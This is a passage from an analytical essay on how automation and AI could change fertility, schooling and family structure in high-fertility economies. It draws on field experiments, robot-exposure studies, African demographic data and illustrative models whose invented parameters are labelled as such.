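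In the quantity-quality model, parents have fewer children and educate them more when schooling pays better. Comparing places is a poor test of this, because places where schooling pays well are usually richer and more urban too. Jensen avoided this problem in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* with a randomized experiment in villages 50 to 150 kilometres from Delhi.

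The experiment concerned call centres, data entry, claims processing and other office work that firms do for distant clients. These jobs usually required 10 to 12 years of schooling and paid about twice what people with similar schooling earned elsewhere. In 2003 the industry was so new that nobody in the surveyed households worked in it. Jensen picked 80 villages at random to receive recruiters and 80 to go without. The recruiters, who helped only women, held a session of four to six hours once a year for three years. They described the jobs, explained how to apply and ran practice interviews.

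The table shows the results in 2006. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Villages without recruiters | Effect of recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women 18–24 working for pay away from home | 21% | +2.4 points |
| Women 18–24 taking a training course | 0.5% | +2.8 points |
| Women 18–24 married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Women 18–24 with a child | 43% | −5.7 points |
| Children wanted by women 18–24 | 3.0 | −0.35 |
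| Girls 6–17 in school | 76% | +5.0 points |

The changes among schoolgirls are the best evidence here that parents respond to the returns to schooling. Most of these girls were too young to get an office job during the experiment, so their parents must have been thinking of jobs in later years. Enrolment rose most among girls aged 11 to 17, and girls also became better nourished. Nothing changed for boys, whom the recruiters did not help. The effects on girls and young women also appeared in families where nobody else had enough schooling to qualify for the jobs, so higher earnings by a mother or an older brother cannot explain them.

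Three years is too short to tell whether the women will have fewer children or only have them later. They wanted about 12 per cent fewer, but people do not always have the number they say they want. Even delay alone slows population growth, because it lengthens the gap between generations. Suppose every woman has two daughters who grow up to have children of their own. If mothers are on average 27 years older than their daughters, the population grows about 13-fold in a century. If they are 29 years older, it grows about 11-fold.

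Jensen does not apply the results to all of rural India, since these villages were larger than most and closer to a big city. Families in remote places might respond less, because their daughters would have to move away to take such a job.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Sewing jobs need less schooling than office jobs, and far more women have held them. Bangladesh's garment industry employed 40,000 people in 1983 and about 4 million three decades later, most of them women. For *Manufacturing Growth and the Lives of Bangladeshi Women*, Heath and Mobarak (2014) surveyed 1,395 households in 60 villages near Dhaka, 44 of which were within commuting distance of a garment factory. They compared girls in these 44 villages with girls in the other 16, and with girls who had grown up in the same villages before the factories came.

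Girls with the average 6.4 years of exposure to nearby factories were 28 per cent less likely to marry in any given year and 29 per cent less likely to have a first child. Marriages fell most among the youngest teenagers, who were too young for most factories to hire. Many were probably still in school. Employers prefer workers who can read and keep records, and in the median factory village girls gained 1.5 years of schooling relative to their brothers. Older girls postponed marriage partly because they were working.

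Factory locations were not random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Indian experiment. The villages near factories were closer to Dhaka, and their older men were better educated. But marriage and birth trends had been similar in both groups of villages before the factories arrived, and boys near factories did not marry later. The schooling result is less clear because boys near factories also gained schooling. Higher family incomes or other changes near the city may account for part of the girls' gain. Heath and Mobarak measured when women had their first child, but not how many children they eventually had.

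Factory jobs can also draw teenagers out of school. Enrolment among 17- and 18-year-old girls was slightly lower near the Bangladeshi factories, and Heath and Mobarak cite research by Atkin showing that export factories in Mexico led older children to drop out. Whether a job gives teenagers a reason to stay in school or to leave depends on whether it requires a certificate.

Neither study shows whether parents who kept their daughters in school went on to have fewer children themselves, which the quantity-quality model predicts. Another common test, which Hannusch and Yum mention, examines the reverse effect by using twin births to find out whether an unplanned extra child reduces each child's schooling. The prediction that parents have fewer children when schooling pays better therefore rests mainly on theory and on long-run patterns such as Vogl's. The evidence that schooling delays the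 daughters' own births is much stronger, and some of it comes from Africa. Jensen cites an experiment in Kenya by Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, in which free school uniforms reduced the share of girls who had ever married or been pregnant by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

### If AI lowers the pay of office work

If AI made clerical and professional jobs scarcer or worse paid, families could react in two opposite ways.

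Parents might give up on schooling their children. In the quantity-quality model, they would then spend less on each child and have more children. Their daughters would leave school earlier and probably marry earlier too.

They might instead compete harder for the jobs that remained. Suppose 100 young people in a town are looking for office work. Twenty have a college diploma and 80 have only finished secondary school. There are 40 office jobs, and AI removes half of them. This table compares two ways employers might fill the other 20.

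| | Diploma holders hired | Secondary leavers hired | Advantage of a diploma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 of 20 (60%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 25 points |
| After, if employers cut both groups equally | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 12.5 points |
| After, if employers favour diplomas | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 50 points |

If an office job pays $1,000 a year more than other work, a diploma was worth an average of $250 a year before AI. The same loss of jobs could lower that value to $125 or raise it to $500. If it rose to $500, parents who could afford college would have a stronger reason to pay for it and to have fewer children, but their spending would not create more office jobs. If 40 young people earned diplomas instead of 20, at least half of the 40 would still not get an office job.

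Both reactions could happen in the same town. When employers favour diplomas, people who stop after secondary school get an office job only 10 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent. Families who cannot afford college might then stop paying for secondary school, while richer families might pay for more schooling. Births could rise among poorer families and fall among richer ones.

Some evidence from China fits the idea of a contest. *China's Automation Boom Linked to Plummeting Birth Rates*, an unsigned summary of a study, reports that college enrolment rose by 5.8 per cent among 16- to 24-year-olds exposed to industrial robots. But young people may also study longer because they cannot find work and so give up less pay by staying in class. That would raise enrolment even if a degree had become less valuable.

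To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow towns that lose a lot of office work and compare them with similar towns that had little to lose. Three measurements would help most:

- The difference in pay and employment between people with primary, secondary and college education. It should shrink if schooling is losing its value, and grow at the top if a contest is under way.
- Spending on fees and tutoring by families whose own income has not changed. Families that have lost income may take children out of school because they can't pay, whatever they think schooling is worth.
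- Later births to parents who already have a child or two in school. Enrolment alone cannot show whether parents have traded schooling for more children.

Parents' beliefs about the returns to schooling may affect enrolment as much as the actual returns do. An earlier experiment by Jensen in the Dominican Republic, which gave boys information about those returns, also found that schooling responds to expected returns. Reports that AI has made diplomas worthless could therefore reduce enrolment before local pay changes.

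### Would losing these jobs reverse their effects?

Software can now do much of the call-centre, data-entry and transcription work that the Delhi recruiters offered, and sewing robots could eventually threaten garment jobs. The simplest expectation is that losing these jobs would reverse their effects on families. In the Indian villages, the share of women aged 18 to 24 with a child would then rise from about 37 per cent back to 43 per cent. The response of the schoolgirls' parents suggests that the reversal could begin before anyone lost a job, as soon as parents stopped expecting such work for their daughters.

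Several things could prevent a full reversal. Women who stayed in school because of these jobs keep their education, and educated women tend to marry later, use contraception more and send their own daughters to school. The experiment also raised the share of unmarried women who expected to work for pay before marriage from 30 to 43 per cent, and more women expected to return to work once their children had grown up. Some of them would look for other jobs if call centres closed, although broad automation might make those scarce too.

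Young men's jobs also affect when couples marry. The recruiters helped only women, and the garment industry changed women's work much more than men's, so both gave women more reason to delay marriage without making it harder for men to support a family. Broad automation would affect both sexes. A young woman who lost the prospect of an office job might be ready to marry earlier, but young men without work may have to wait years where a groom or his family must pay for a wedding, a house or a gift to the bride's parents.

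Most high-fertility economies also have few such jobs to lose. If AI prevents an outsourcing industry from developing in Chad, girls' families there will not change their behaviour, and births will fall more slowly than they would have with one.

In the invented country with a total fertility rate of 5.0, women have an average of 0.5 births before the age of 20. Even if new jobs prevented all of these births for good, the rate would fall only to 4.5. For new jobs to reduce family size much further, women would have to stop having children earlier or want fewer of them, as the young women in the Indian experiment said they did.

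### Industrial robots and births in the United States and Europe

Researchers have directly measured the effects on births of only one recent form of automation, industrial robots. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021) studied 741 local labour markets in the United States from 2005 to 2016 in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later installed nationally. If a fifth of a town's workers made cars in 1990, and carmakers later installed 10 robots per 1,000 workers, cars would add 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the town's exposure.

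Local prosperity or changes in American family life might have affected both robots and births. To reduce this problem, Anelli and colleagues used only the part of the growth in robots that they could predict from the same industries in Europe. They then calculated the effect of 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Men's income | −5.8% |
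| Women's income | No clear change |
| Marriage | No clear change |
| Divorce | +9% |
| Cohabitation | +10% |
| Births within marriage | −12% |
| Births outside marriage | +15% |
| All births | No change |

Total births did not change because two large changes offset each other. Robots mostly replaced men in factories, while women's participation in the workforce rose. There are two main explanations for why this would weaken marriage. In Becker's theory, a couple gains less from marrying when the man's earnings are closer to the woman's, because they have less reason to divide paid work and housework. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that a man without a steady wage has less to offer as a husband. In the American data, men lost ground both relative to women and in absolute terms, so Anelli and colleagues cannot tell which explanation mattered more.

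Robots generally had small effects on births in Europe. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* cites research finding that they slightly lowered birth rates among less-educated groups in some countries. The declines were clearest in regions with a lot of manufacturing or few highly educated people, particularly in Germany. Births may have risen in some better-educated and growing regions. This fits the idea that the effect depends on whether robots improve or worsen local people's job prospects.

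The timing of births matters in Europe too. In the model from *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, changes in when women have children go together with changes in how many remain childless among women with medium or high education, but hardly among those with little education.

### Robots in China

China was a middle-income country when it began installing robots in large numbers, so it is a little closer to the high-fertility economies. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025), in *How do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced employment by 7 per cent and hourly earnings by 8 per cent. People who kept their jobs worked 8 per cent more hours. The losses fell mainly on less-educated workers and were larger for men. Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024), in *Robots, gender economic opportunities and household adjustment*, likewise found that gaps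 between men and women in employment, income and hours shrank more in regions that introduced robots.

*Crisis or New Norm?*, presented at a conference in August 2026, linked the number of robots in each Chinese province to 53,230 survey responses from 2006 to 2018. People in provinces with more robots married later and less often, divorced more and intended to have fewer children. They also put less weight on children's duties to their parents. If robots caused that last difference, automation could weaken support for the old even in families whose children kept their jobs. But China has only about thirty provinces, and those with the most robots also tend to be richer and more urban, which could produce the same differences in attitudes.

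The only figures for births come from *China's Automation Boom Linked to Plummeting Birth Rates*, which reports 9.4 per cent fewer children on average among people more exposed to robots, and 27.7 per cent fewer among manufacturing workers. It is a secondhand account, which is weak support for such large effects. China's limits on family size also prevented many couples from responding to automation by having more children.

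### AI and unequal fertility

AI could affect births in ways that industrial robots do not. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) discusses how AI might widen differences in family size between social groups over the next two decades. The essay deals mainly with richer countries and does not test these possibilities.

The job market is the most important way AI could affect births. Adserà expects highly educated people to work alongside AI more often and earn more, while less-educated people face insecure work and may delay having children or have fewer. Women are more likely than men to hold jobs that AI could affect, but many of those jobs, such as teaching and nursing, may benefit from it. AI could also make it easier to work from home, or let employers monitor their staff so closely that parents work longer hours.

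AI may also improve fertility treatment, which richer couples can more easily afford. Dating apps may pair people with others of similar education, which concentrates income in fewer households. Social media feeds may influence people's views on the right age to have children and how much a child costs. In high-fertility economies, fertility treatment and dating apps will probably matter little for some time. Social media could matter sooner, because a teenager in a village needs only a cheap phone to see how families live elsewhere.

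The same job losses could affect inequality differently in poor countries. Adserà worries that less-educated people in rich countries will be unable to have the children they want. In high-fertility economies, women with little schooling usually have the largest families. If hardship led them to have fewer children, the gap in family size between them and educated women would narrow. If AI instead led parents to take their daughters out of school, the gap might stay the same while more women had little schooling and large families.

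AI might also do housework, which would reduce the time it takes to raise children. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who estimated that within a decade machines could take over 44 per cent of the time people spend on housework but only 28 per cent of the time they spend on care. Many women in Niger spend their time carrying water and firewood and pounding grain. A tap or a diesel mill would save them more time than a household robot and cost much less.

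### Applying these results to high-fertility economies

The robot studies come from places where most couples have one or two children, so they mainly concern whether and when people start a family. For example, an American couple who lose a factory wage may put off their first baby until they can afford a home. In Niger, couples are more often deciding whether to have a fifth or sixth child. A farming couple with four children already have a home, and they may think more about whether they will have enough help with work such as herding goats.

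In the United States, births outside marriage made up for the fall in births within it. In Niger and Chad, though, most women marry before 18 and few have children outside marriage. If young men there could not afford to marry, births outside marriage would make up for less of the fall, and total births might drop by more than in the United States. But a girl's parents might respond to hard times by marrying her off sooner, often to an older man who already has land or an income.

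Workers who lost jobs to robots in Europe and the United States could often find service jobs, and many could claim unemployment benefits. Broad automation could eliminate those service jobs too, and few workers in high-fertility economies can claim unemployment benefits. The effects on families could therefore be larger than any in the robot studies.

Most importantly, American and European parents do not depend on their children's wages in old age. When a robot took over a job in Ohio, it changed a young man's marriage prospects and how much a couple could spend on a baby, but hardly changed how much financial support they could expect from that child when they were 70. The finding that robots left total births in America unchanged therefore cannot be used to predict how parents in Chad would respond if they expected their children to have no work.

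## Cities, inherited land and the structure of families

Families who lose work on the land often look for it in towns, where women have fewer children. Automation could therefore lower births by moving families to towns. How far births fell would depend on the work these families found and the marriage and inheritance customs they brought with them.

### The gap between city and village

*Fertility Transition Across Subnational Areas of Sub-Saharan Africa* (Sánchez-Páez and Schoumaker, 2026) uses household surveys to estimate total fertility rates in the capital or largest city, other towns and villages of 34 countries. The table shows how many countries were in each fertility range in their latest survey.

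| Births per woman | Capital or largest city | Other towns | Villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4.5–6.0 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 3.0–4.5 | 17 | 22 | 4 |
| Under 3.0 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

In 2012, women in Niger had on average 5.3 children in the capital, Niamey, 5.8 in other towns and 8.1 in villages. A 2021 survey put the national rate at 6.2, down from 7.6. In Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, women had 1.8. Niamey was closer to Niger's villages than to Addis Ababa, so city life does not by itself lead to small families.

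By 2018, women in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole had about 3.4 children in capitals, just over 4 in other towns and close to 6 in villages, according to Schoumaker and Sánchez-Páez's *Identifying fertility stalls by place of residence in sub-Saharan Africa*.

This gap opened as births fell. Lerch (2019), in *Regional variations in the rural-urban fertility gradient in the global South*, compared women by year of birth. African women born shortly before the decline began had equally large families in villages and towns, but among those born some fifty years later, village women had 50% more children than town women. Rural fertility in Africa typically fell below six children per woman 21 years after urban fertility did. In Asia the lag was only five years, perhaps because governments there pushed birth control in villages early.

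### How much of the decline came from urban growth

A country's fertility rate can fall because more women live in towns, or because women in towns or villages have fewer children than before. A rough calculation for sub-Saharan Africa can separate these two causes. The birth rates below are rounded from Schoumaker and Sánchez-Páez's estimates, and the urban shares are approximate.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
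|---|---|---|
| Share of women in towns and cities | 20% | 40% |
| Births per woman in towns and cities | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Births per woman in villages | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Births per woman overall | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The overall fertility rate fell by 2.1 births per woman. The urban share of the population rose by 20 percentage points, and the gap between village and town fertility averaged 1.45 births, so urban growth accounts for about 0.3 of the fall. Smaller families in towns account for about 0.8 and smaller families in villages for about 1.0. Migration alone contributed less than 0.3, because towns also grow when their own residents have children.

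Villages have probably mattered even more since 2005. *Cities No Longer Lead Fertility Decline in Sub-Saharan Africa, New Research Reveals*, from the research organization Population Reference Bureau, describes a newer analysis by the same two demographers. They found that the decline in births had stalled in the main city of 23 out of 37 countries, at about five children per woman in Niamey, just under four in Lagos and about three in Nairobi. Slow urbanization has also limited how much cities contribute to the decline, according to a summary of Schoumaker's work in LSHTM's *Fertility stalls in sub-Saharan Africa*.

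Migrants from the countryside do not seem to have caused the stalls. They raise the average number of births in most capitals, but Schoumaker and Sánchez-Páez found that births had also stopped falling among women born in the capitals.

### Why city women have fewer children

*Fertility Decline in Urban and Rural Areas of Developing Countries* (Lerch 2019) reports, using data from 55 countries, that women who moved from village to town had 16 per cent fewer children than women who stayed in the countryside and 14 per cent more than women raised in towns. If village women had 6.0 children on average, migrants would have about 5.0 and women raised in towns about 4.4. Women who want fewer children are more likely to leave the countryside, which explains some of the difference between 6.0 and 5.0, and so part of the gap between village and town.

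On these figures, if a tenth of a country's women moved from villages to towns, its fertility rate would fall by at most 0.1 births per woman in the first generation. The fall could reach 0.16 once the migrants' daughters had grown up in town. Fertility might fall less among people forced off the land by machines than it did among earlier migrants, who mostly chose to go.

City women have fewer births than village women mainly because they use more contraception. Sánchez-Páez and Schoumaker start from the 15.8 children a woman could have on average if nothing limited her fertility, and estimate how many births each limit prevents. Contraception prevents 3.4 births per woman in capitals and 2.1 in villages. Later or less frequent unions prevent 1.9 in capitals and 1.5 in villages. Abortion prevents 1.6 in capitals and 0.7 in villages, but these figures come from a statistical model because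 few countries have reliable counts.

Breastfeeding and abstaining from sex after a birth prevent more births than contraception does in both villages and capital cities. They prevent 6.3 births per woman in villages and a little over five in capitals. If city women shorten these periods without using more contraception, births can rise. PRB gives this as one explanation for the stalls in fertility decline, along with slow growth in contraceptive use and a continuing wish for large families.

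These figures show how women avoid births, but not why they want to. Yamada points to the higher cost of housing, schooling and health care in cities, and to small homes without room for many children or for relatives who could look after them. City children also have no herding or weeding to do, although they can mind a stall or carry goods. Schools and office jobs are closer too. These influences are hard to measure separately because a family that moves to town encounters them all at once.

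### Cities without factories

Many cities in nineteenth-century Europe and North America grew around mills and factories, but many African cities have grown with few of either. Money from oil, minerals, export crops and foreign aid pays for government jobs and construction in the capital, and most other residents trade or provide services to one another. This matters for births because a market trader can look after a baby and have a ten-year-old help her while she works, which a factory worker cannot easily do. The trader also has no employer to enrol her in a pension scheme.

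The simple model of family size can show the difference if the cost of each child also includes rent and school fees. This table uses the same invented preferences as before, and each woman again has $600 of other resources.

| | She could earn | Each child's help | Rent and fees per child | Children on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village farmer | $400 | $8 | $0 | 6.25 |
| City trader | $500 | $5 | $10 | 4.0 |
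| City factory worker | $800 | $0 | $10 | 3.1 |

Moving to the city lowers births for both women, but less for the trader. The real difference could be larger, because the model sets a child's share of a woman's time at a tenth in either job.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The stalls in African capitals fit it, as does the large contribution of manufacturing to falling births in the American South. But in Lerch's comparison of regions, urban women's completed fertility fell from about six children to three in Africa roughly as fast as in Asia and Latin America. Addis Ababa reached 1.8 births per woman without becoming a major manufacturing city. A lack of factories may slow the decline in some cities, but it doesn't prevent very low fertility.

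If automation pushed people off farms without creating urban jobs, more traders would compete for the same customers. Suppose this cut the trader's potential earnings from $500 to $350. She would give up less by having a child, so the model would predict 4.75 children instead of 4.0. That is only slightly fewer than the five the village farmer would have if she stayed and a machine took over her children's work. But if the new arrivals also raised rent and fees from $10 to about $18 per child, the trader would again have four.

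Very poor city families might also have fewer children because they could not feed more, an effect this version of the model leaves out. Even so, moving to a city would probably reduce births much less among people who moved because they had lost their work than among people who moved to a better job.

### Families spread between town and village

Migration also changes who lives together. Suppose an old couple live on a farm with their two married sons, the sons' wives and four grandchildren. Both younger couples move to the city and rent separate rooms. One couple takes its two children along, and the other leaves its two with the grandparents. The household of ten has become three households of four, four and two people, but the family still has the same ten members.

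Parents who work in the city and leave their children with grandparents save on rent and can both work full days. The grandparents get company and help with chores, but depend on money the parents send to feed the children. If the parents then lose their jobs to automation, that money may stop while the grandparents are still caring for the children.

Grandparents who care for children can also make larger families affordable. If the city trader's mother did a fifth of the childcare, the time cost of each child would fall from $50 to $40, and the trader would have nearly five children instead of four. If automation reduced older people's farm work but still left them enough to live on, it could therefore make it easier for their daughters to have children.

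Farm machines could help old people stay in the village after their children leave. A couple in their seventies may be unable to weed two hectares, but they could manage the farm if a neighbour's robot did the weeding. They would need cash to hire the robot, however, and it would usually have to come from a child or a pension.

Households are also changing because polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, is becoming less common. *Prevalence of young children in polygynous households in sub-Saharan Africa*, by Treleaven and Banchoff, shows that the share of children under five living in polygynous households has fallen even faster than the share of marriages that are polygynous in almost every country since 2000. A smaller share of young children therefore live with another of their father's wives who could look after them while their mother works.

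### Land that passes to one heir

Some African ethnic groups pass the family's land to a single heir, usually the eldest son, while others divide it among the children. Fontenay, Gobbi and Goni (2024), in *Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa*, linked these inheritance customs in more than 800 groups to modern surveys in 24 countries. They compared people on either side of the old borders between groups, who often share the same soil, climate and markets. Hannusch and Yum report the result as roughly one more child per woman in groups where land passes to one heir.

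Parents who must divide their land have a reason to limit the number of heirs. Four children who split four hectares get one hectare each, which may be too little to farm well. If one child inherits all the land, the farm stays whole, and the other children can work on it too.

Hannusch and Yum's two models of these customs can be written as one formula. If e is the percentage by which the children's total farm income rises when their number rises by 1 per cent, parents choose

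n* = φ(1 − θ)e/(θ + (1 − θ)e)

Hannusch and Yum set e at 1 when a single heir inherits the land, so doubling the number of children doubles the children's total income. Dividing the land among heirs makes e smaller. If φ is 10 and θ is 0.5, parents have five children when e is 1 and 4.1 when e is 0.7. These values are invented, but the difference of 0.9 children is close to the measured one.

An e of 1 is high, since a fifth worker on a small farm usually adds less than the first. The argument only requires that an extra child adds more to an undivided farm than to a divided one. The comparison along borders is good evidence that something about these groups affects births, but neighbouring groups can also differ in their marriage customs or religion. Evidence from another continent strengthens the case that inheritance matters. Hannusch and Yum cite research on France, where the Revolution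 required parents to divide their property among their children, which contributed to the country's unusually early fall in births.

### Bride prices and polygyny

Where polygyny is common, a groom usually pays the bride's father a bride price. *Polygyny, Fertility, and Savings* (Tertilt, 2005) presents a model in which this payment encourages large families, because fathers keep the money paid for their daughters while sons pay for their own wives. Daughters are therefore a good investment, and men rely on children for their old age instead of saving in other ways.

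Some men can have two wives without leaving other men unmarried if men marry younger women and the population is growing. In the countries Tertilt studied, husbands were about seven years older than their wives and the population grew by 2.7 per cent a year. Each group of brides was therefore about 20 per cent larger than the group of men seven years older, which was enough for one man in five to have two wives.

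When Tertilt bans polygyny in the model, the demand for brides falls and fathers have to pay dowries to marry off their daughters. Daughters become an expense, births fall by 40 per cent, and men save more. The result depends on men preferring younger wives and on unmarried daughters being costly to their fathers. If bride prices survived the ban, fathers would still profit from daughters and births would fall by less.

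The 40 per cent comes entirely from the model, since no country provided a test of such a ban. In 1980 women had 6.7 children in highly polygynous African countries and 4.5 in monogamous countries near the equator. But they had 6.2 in African countries where polygyny was less common, so most of the gap between 6.7 and 4.5 may reflect other differences between Africa and the rest of the tropics. The predicted rise in savings is also uncertain. It was 35 per cent in an early version of Tertilt's paper and, according to Hannusch and Yum, about 70 per cent in the published version.

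*The role of polygyny in sub-Saharan Africa's fertility decline*, by Chae and Agadjanian, compares surveys from 1995–2005 and 2012–2023 in 23 countries. Between the two periods, polygyny became less common without a ban, and the total fertility rate fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

| Women aged 15–49 | Share, earlier | Share, later | Births per woman, earlier | Births per woman, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
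| In polygynous unions | 23% | 16% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| In monogamous unions | 47% | 49% | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Not in a union | 30% | 35% | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Chae and Agadjanian attribute more than half a birth of the decline to the smaller share of women in polygynous unions. That figure leaves out births in the two groups that grew, women in monogamous unions and unmarried women. When those births are counted, the change in marriage patterns accounts for only about 0.2 births of the decline, and smaller families within each group account for the rest. The 0.2 comes mainly from more women being unmarried, since at the start women in monogamous unions had slightly more children than those in polygynous ones.

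Polygyny has a larger effect on the number of children a man has. *Male Fertility and Internal Migration in Rural and Urban Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that urban men aged 50 to 65 had about nine children on average in the early 1990s and slightly more than six in recent years. The average for rural men fell by only 1.5, from 9.4, perhaps because polygyny remains more common in villages. A man whose two wives have four children each may have more people to turn to in old age than either wife, if each wife relies only on her own children.

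### If land and machines earn most farm income

When people farm by hand, a family with more workers can usually produce more. If machines did most of the work, the harvest would depend mainly on how much land and equipment the family had, and another child would add little. In the inheritance formula, e would decrease under both customs. The table uses invented values of e to show the direction of the change.

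| | Land passes to one heir | Children divide the land |
|---|---|---|
| Farming by hand | 5.0 children (e = 1) | 4.1 children (e = 0.7) |
| Machines do most of the work | 2.3 children (e = 0.3) | 1.7 children (e = 0.2) |

The figures in the second row are too low to use as a forecast, because the model assumes that parents value children only for the income those children will have. The gap between the two customs shrinks but remains, because large machines work badly on small plots. Small robots that farmers could hire by the hour might work as well on one hectare as on four. The fear of dividing the land would then matter less, and families under the two customs might become more alike.

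Owning land would also give parents more security in old age than relying on their children's wages. They could rent it out, or keep control of it until they died so that the heir had a reason to look after them. In the safety-first example, parents needed four children when each had a 50 per cent chance of supporting them. If an heir with land and machines had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, one child would be enough. Parents who insisted on a son would need two births on average.

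Where custom gives the land to a single heir, younger brothers would lose most. They now work on the family farm, but an heir with machines would not need them, and they might find little work in town. Families without secure rights to land would lose the value of their children's work and gain no rent. Much African land belongs to lineages or is controlled by chiefs, who could be tempted to lease it to large automated farms.

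Bride prices would probably fall if most men earned less. In Hannusch and Yum's model of polygyny, a man has √p children with each wife, where p is the bride price. If men's incomes fell by 36 per cent and the number of women per man stayed the same, the bride price would also have to fall by 36 per cent for all the women to marry. Births per wife would then fall by 20 per cent, for example from five to four.

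However, if a few men owned most of the land and machines, polygyny could become more common among them. Tertilt describes work by Lagerlöf in which inequality between men allows the rich to marry more wives. Poor men might then marry late or not at all, while most women still married and had children. The share of men with no children to support them in old age could rise even if births per woman hardly changed.

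Some reasons for having children do not depend on farm income. Álvarez-Aragón (2025), in *Paths to the Rainforests*, finds higher fertility among Africans who believe that their ancestors want the lineage to continue and may be reborn into it. Machines would not remove the wish to continue the lineage, though a couple could satisfy it with fewer children if they were confident that those children would survive and have children of their own.

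## Four automation scenarios worked through

The four scenarios are easier to compare when the same family goes through each. Carneiro, Kraftman and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable one in *Accelerating birth timing to access cash transfers?* In 2014 they surveyed 1,743 non-pregnant women, and their husbands, in rural north-west Nigeria. The average wife was 24 and her husband 41, and about four children lived with them. Women in the region have about six surviving children by the end of childbearing. Most of the husbands farmed, and more than 70 per cent of the households lived on less than $1.90 a day per person.

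To fit this couple, the simple model of family size needs to include the husband's earnings and the cost of food and schooling. The number of children is then

n = b(w + y)/(w/10 + f + s − k)

The wife could earn w a year if she spent all her time working, and each child takes a tenth of her time. Her husband earns y. Each child costs f in food and s in school fees, and does work worth k. The couple devotes a share b of its resources to children.

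| | Value per year | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's earnings (y) | $1,900 | Measured |
| Wife's possible earnings (w) | $400 | Measured earnings of $250, scaled up for time spent on four children |
| Food per child (f) | $100 | Assumed; measured spending was at most about $140 per person |
| School fees per child (s) | $10 | Assumed |
| Each child's help (k) | $40 | Assumed; relative to food, half of what Maya children produced |
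| Share devoted to children (b) | 28.7% | Chosen to give six children |

A child costs $40 of the mother's time, $100 of food and $10 of fees, less $40 of help, for a net cost of $110. The couple devotes $660 of its $2,300 to children, so it has six. Because b was chosen to give this result, only the changes from six are informative.

### What each scenario changes

The sizes of the changes in this table are all assumptions. The last column gives the nearest measurement from earlier research. Only the measurements for children's work and the mother's time come from Nigeria.

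| | AI tools that raise earnings | Automation abroad | Automation at home | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's work | Worth 20% more | Worth 10% less | Worth nothing | Where families used tractors, children were 15 points less likely to work |
| Grown children's earnings | Up 20% | Down 10% | Half as many work, for half the pay | More robots in China: employment down 7%, hourly pay down 8% |
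| Mother's time cost per child | $48 | $36 | $20 | Cash trial in Nigeria: wives' earnings up 78%, births unchanged |
| Returns to schooling | Unchanged at first | Lower | Close to zero; parents stop paying fees | Office jobs in India: girls' enrolment up 5 points |
| Parents' earnings | Up 20% | Down 10% | Halved | Boll weevil: farm income down 8%, slightly fewer young children |
| Pension | None | None | None, or $300 a year | Namibia: 0.5 to 0.75 fewer children |

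The next table shows the results. In the first column, the couple spends the same share of its resources on children as before. In the second, it spends the same $660 whatever its income. The third column is the safety-first target for parents who accept a 10 per cent risk of destitution. It assumes each child has a 50 per cent chance of providing support today, 60 per cent with better tools, 40 per cent with automation abroad and 30 per cent with automation at home. The last column is the yearly income of an old woman who already has six children, with $100 of her own and $50 from each child in work today.

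| | Children, same share | Children, same $660 | Children needed for safety | Old woman's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4 | $370 |
| AI tools that raise earnings | 7.2 | 6.0 | 3 | $444 |
| Automation abroad | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5 | $333 |
| Automation at home, no payments | 2.8 | 5.5 | 7, or no number is enough | $118 |
| Automation at home, with a pension | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0 | $350–418 |

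### Better tools at home, or machines abroad

Better tools raise the couple's earnings while food costs the same, so they can afford more children. The model gives 7.2 children if spending on them keeps pace with income. The effect reverses if the net cost of a child rises by more than $22 a year, for example because parents pay $15 more in fees and lose $10 of help while the child is at school. After the Green Revolution, the closest precedent, births fell over the following decades as schooling rose and people left farming. For this couple, the most likely result is little change at first and a decline later.

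The number of births also depends on who earns more. The model gives 7.0 children if only the husband's crops bring in 20 per cent more, but 5.8 if only the wife's earnings rise by 20 per cent, because she then gives up more income when she spends time on children. Old people gain in either case if their children earn more. Even with five children instead of six, the old woman would have $390 a year.

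Automation abroad would hardly affect a family that eats most of what it grows and has no relatives overseas. If cheap imports cut the couple's earnings by a tenth, the model predicts 5.4 children, or 5.9 if food prices also fall by a tenth. Births would rise above six if the net cost of a child fell by more than $11. That could happen if parents stopped hoping their children would get office jobs, stopped paying the $10 in fees and had the children work a few more hours. The Indian experiment suggests that girls would then also marry earlier.

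The old woman loses only $37 on average, but a mother who depends mainly on one migrant child could lose most of her support at once.

### Machines that do the work at home

When automation happens at home, a child no longer provides $40 of help. The mother's time is worth half as much and the parents stop paying fees, which together save $30. The net cost of a child therefore rises only from $110 to $120, and these changes alone would reduce the number of children from 6.0 to 5.5. The rest of the fall to 2.8 comes from halving the parents' income. To keep spending $660 on children, the parents would need more than half of their remaining $1,150, so the number of children would probably be well below 5.5 if incomes halved.

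Cheaper food could change this result. If machines also halved the price of food, the couple would have 4.7 children. If the price fell by about two-thirds, the couple would again have six. Broad automation could plausibly lower food prices, but families that sell crops would then lose income too.

The safety-first model gives the opposite result if parents expect job losses to affect their children separately, because they would then need seven children. If they see at least a 10 per cent chance that all their children will lose work together, no number is enough, and they might have only the children they want for other reasons.

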